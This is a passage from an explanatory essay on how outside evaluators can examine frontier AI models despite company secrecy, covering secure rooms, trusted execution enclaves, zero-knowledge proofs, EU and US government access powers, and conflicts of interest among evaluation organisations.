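An evaluator can instead work in a secure room at the company, on the company's computers. Other industries use such rooms for confidential documents, with background checks and escorts for visitors. The evaluator can read material that the company would never send out, and ask staff about it. But hosting evaluators takes up space and employees' time, and they will still remember some of the secrets. The company may also be able to see what they are looking for. This method is already in use with frontier models, as the embedded teams at OpenAI work on site. Goodfire plans to analyse internals there, which goes beyond anything that Charnock and colleagues found in January.

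Secure enclaves, the trusted execution environments described earlier, can let an evaluator test a model without holding its weights or revealing the test questions to the company. The company encrypts its weights and the evaluator encrypts its questions. Each releases its key only after the chip certifies that it is running a program both have approved. The program then runs the tests and returns the results they agreed on. Because the company never sees the questions, it can't train a model to pass them.

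Cai and colleagues found little loss of speed, but Charnock and colleagues note that every party has to be online at the same time. Approving the program in advance suits a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, where evaluators often choose the next question based on the last result. Both sides must also trust the chip's maker.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for some of that trust. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. When it later runs the model, it attaches a proof that the committed weights produced the output. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights.

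Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. A neural network consists largely of multiplications of tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. A checker can choose a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This test takes far less work than multiplying the two tables. If C is wrong, each run has at least a one-in-two chance of catching the error, so the chance of missing it in 20 independent runs is less than one in a million. The checker needs to see the tables to run this test, but zero-knowledge systems use related random checks on disguised numbers.

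An evaluator could use these proofs to confirm that a company's test scores came from a particular model, and customers could check that they were getting the same model. Researchers have also applied the idea to training data. A company might be able to prove to an author that her book is not in its dataset without showing her the dataset, though it would also have to prove that it trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

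Producing a proof takes much more computation than running the model. Charnock and colleagues say enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs must become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at large scale. A proof also shows only which network produced an answer, not why the network produced it.

Contracts and ordinary security have to cover what these methods can't. A company can screen evaluators, limit each person to the files they need and keep a record of what they open. It can also require evaluators to wait before working for a competitor. The open letter says evaluators need protection too, since a company could use a confidentiality agreement to sue someone who publishes an unflattering result. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established good practice.

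### What governments can demand

The EU has the clearest legal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the company's documents don't show whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The wording seems broad enough to include activations, though it doesn't list them. A company that refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks the rules on training summaries.

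These powers are much stronger than those under the Code of Practice, where the company chooses its own evaluators. But the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, so the Commission could find a serious flaw and be unable to publish all the evidence.

In the United States, an executive order in June 2026 called for a formally voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this was not a licensing requirement. The Code's 20 business days cover about the same period, but they are a minimum for most evaluations, whereas the American 30 days are a maximum.

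Companies may find it hard to refuse. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't easily find out what the government's testers examine. Government secrecy adds to the companies' own, as in Deeks's original double black box.

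Government evaluators can also get deep access by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety filters, according to Charnock and colleagues. The companies also shared details of the filters' design, known weaknesses and internal scores. But no British law lets AISI demand a model, so a company could end the arrangement.

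### Who checks the evaluators?

When a company removes evidence from a report, readers have to rely more on the evaluator's judgement, so they need to know whether the evaluator has a reason to go easy on the company.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the organisations behind the open letter are too close to the industry. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, many of which grew with money from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. People also move between the member organisations and the AI companies. For example, the head of Guidelight, who signed the letter, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

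The Forum has its own standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds several gaps in the standard's conflict-of-interest rules. The employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. It also can't prevent evaluators from softening their findings in the hope that the company will invite them back.

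Dependence on companies for access is the hardest problem, because it affects even an evaluator that takes no money. Only a few companies make frontier models, so an evaluator that loses access to one of them loses much of its work. A rule against paying for favourable findings doesn't help, because a company can reward them with future access instead. Funding from a common pool would make an evaluator less dependent on the company's money, but the company would still control access to its model.

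These connections don't prove that the findings are biased. METR has published uncomfortable findings about Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo and Transluce have criticised OpenAI's terms while depending on it for access. People who have worked at AI companies may also know where to look for problems. But the public sees only what evaluators publish, so a few critical reports don't show how often evaluators have softened or dropped other findings.

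Some current safeguards cover evidence that the public won't see. Transluce's complete report will go to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can compare it with the public version. This helps if the committee is willing to act against management, but the committee is part of the organisation being examined. OpenAI can also make formal statements about evidence it won't publish. In 2025, METR received one stating that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A false statement could damage OpenAI if someone exposed it, but readers can't check whether a statement is true.

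*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels to show how far an audit depends on the company's word. The best audits in early 2026 reached the first level. An auditor at the second would see more private information and assess the whole company. An auditor at the fourth could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. If reports stated their level, readers would know how much the auditor had taken on trust.

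The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can penalise them for poor work. An AI version would set standards with the government's approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they are asking for supervision of their own field.

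Such a body could check evaluators without revealing companies' secrets to the public. Its staff could read the full evidence behind a sample of redacted reports and publish whether it supported the conclusions. They could also give evaluators models with planted flaws, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their AI auditor, and publish how many each evaluator found.
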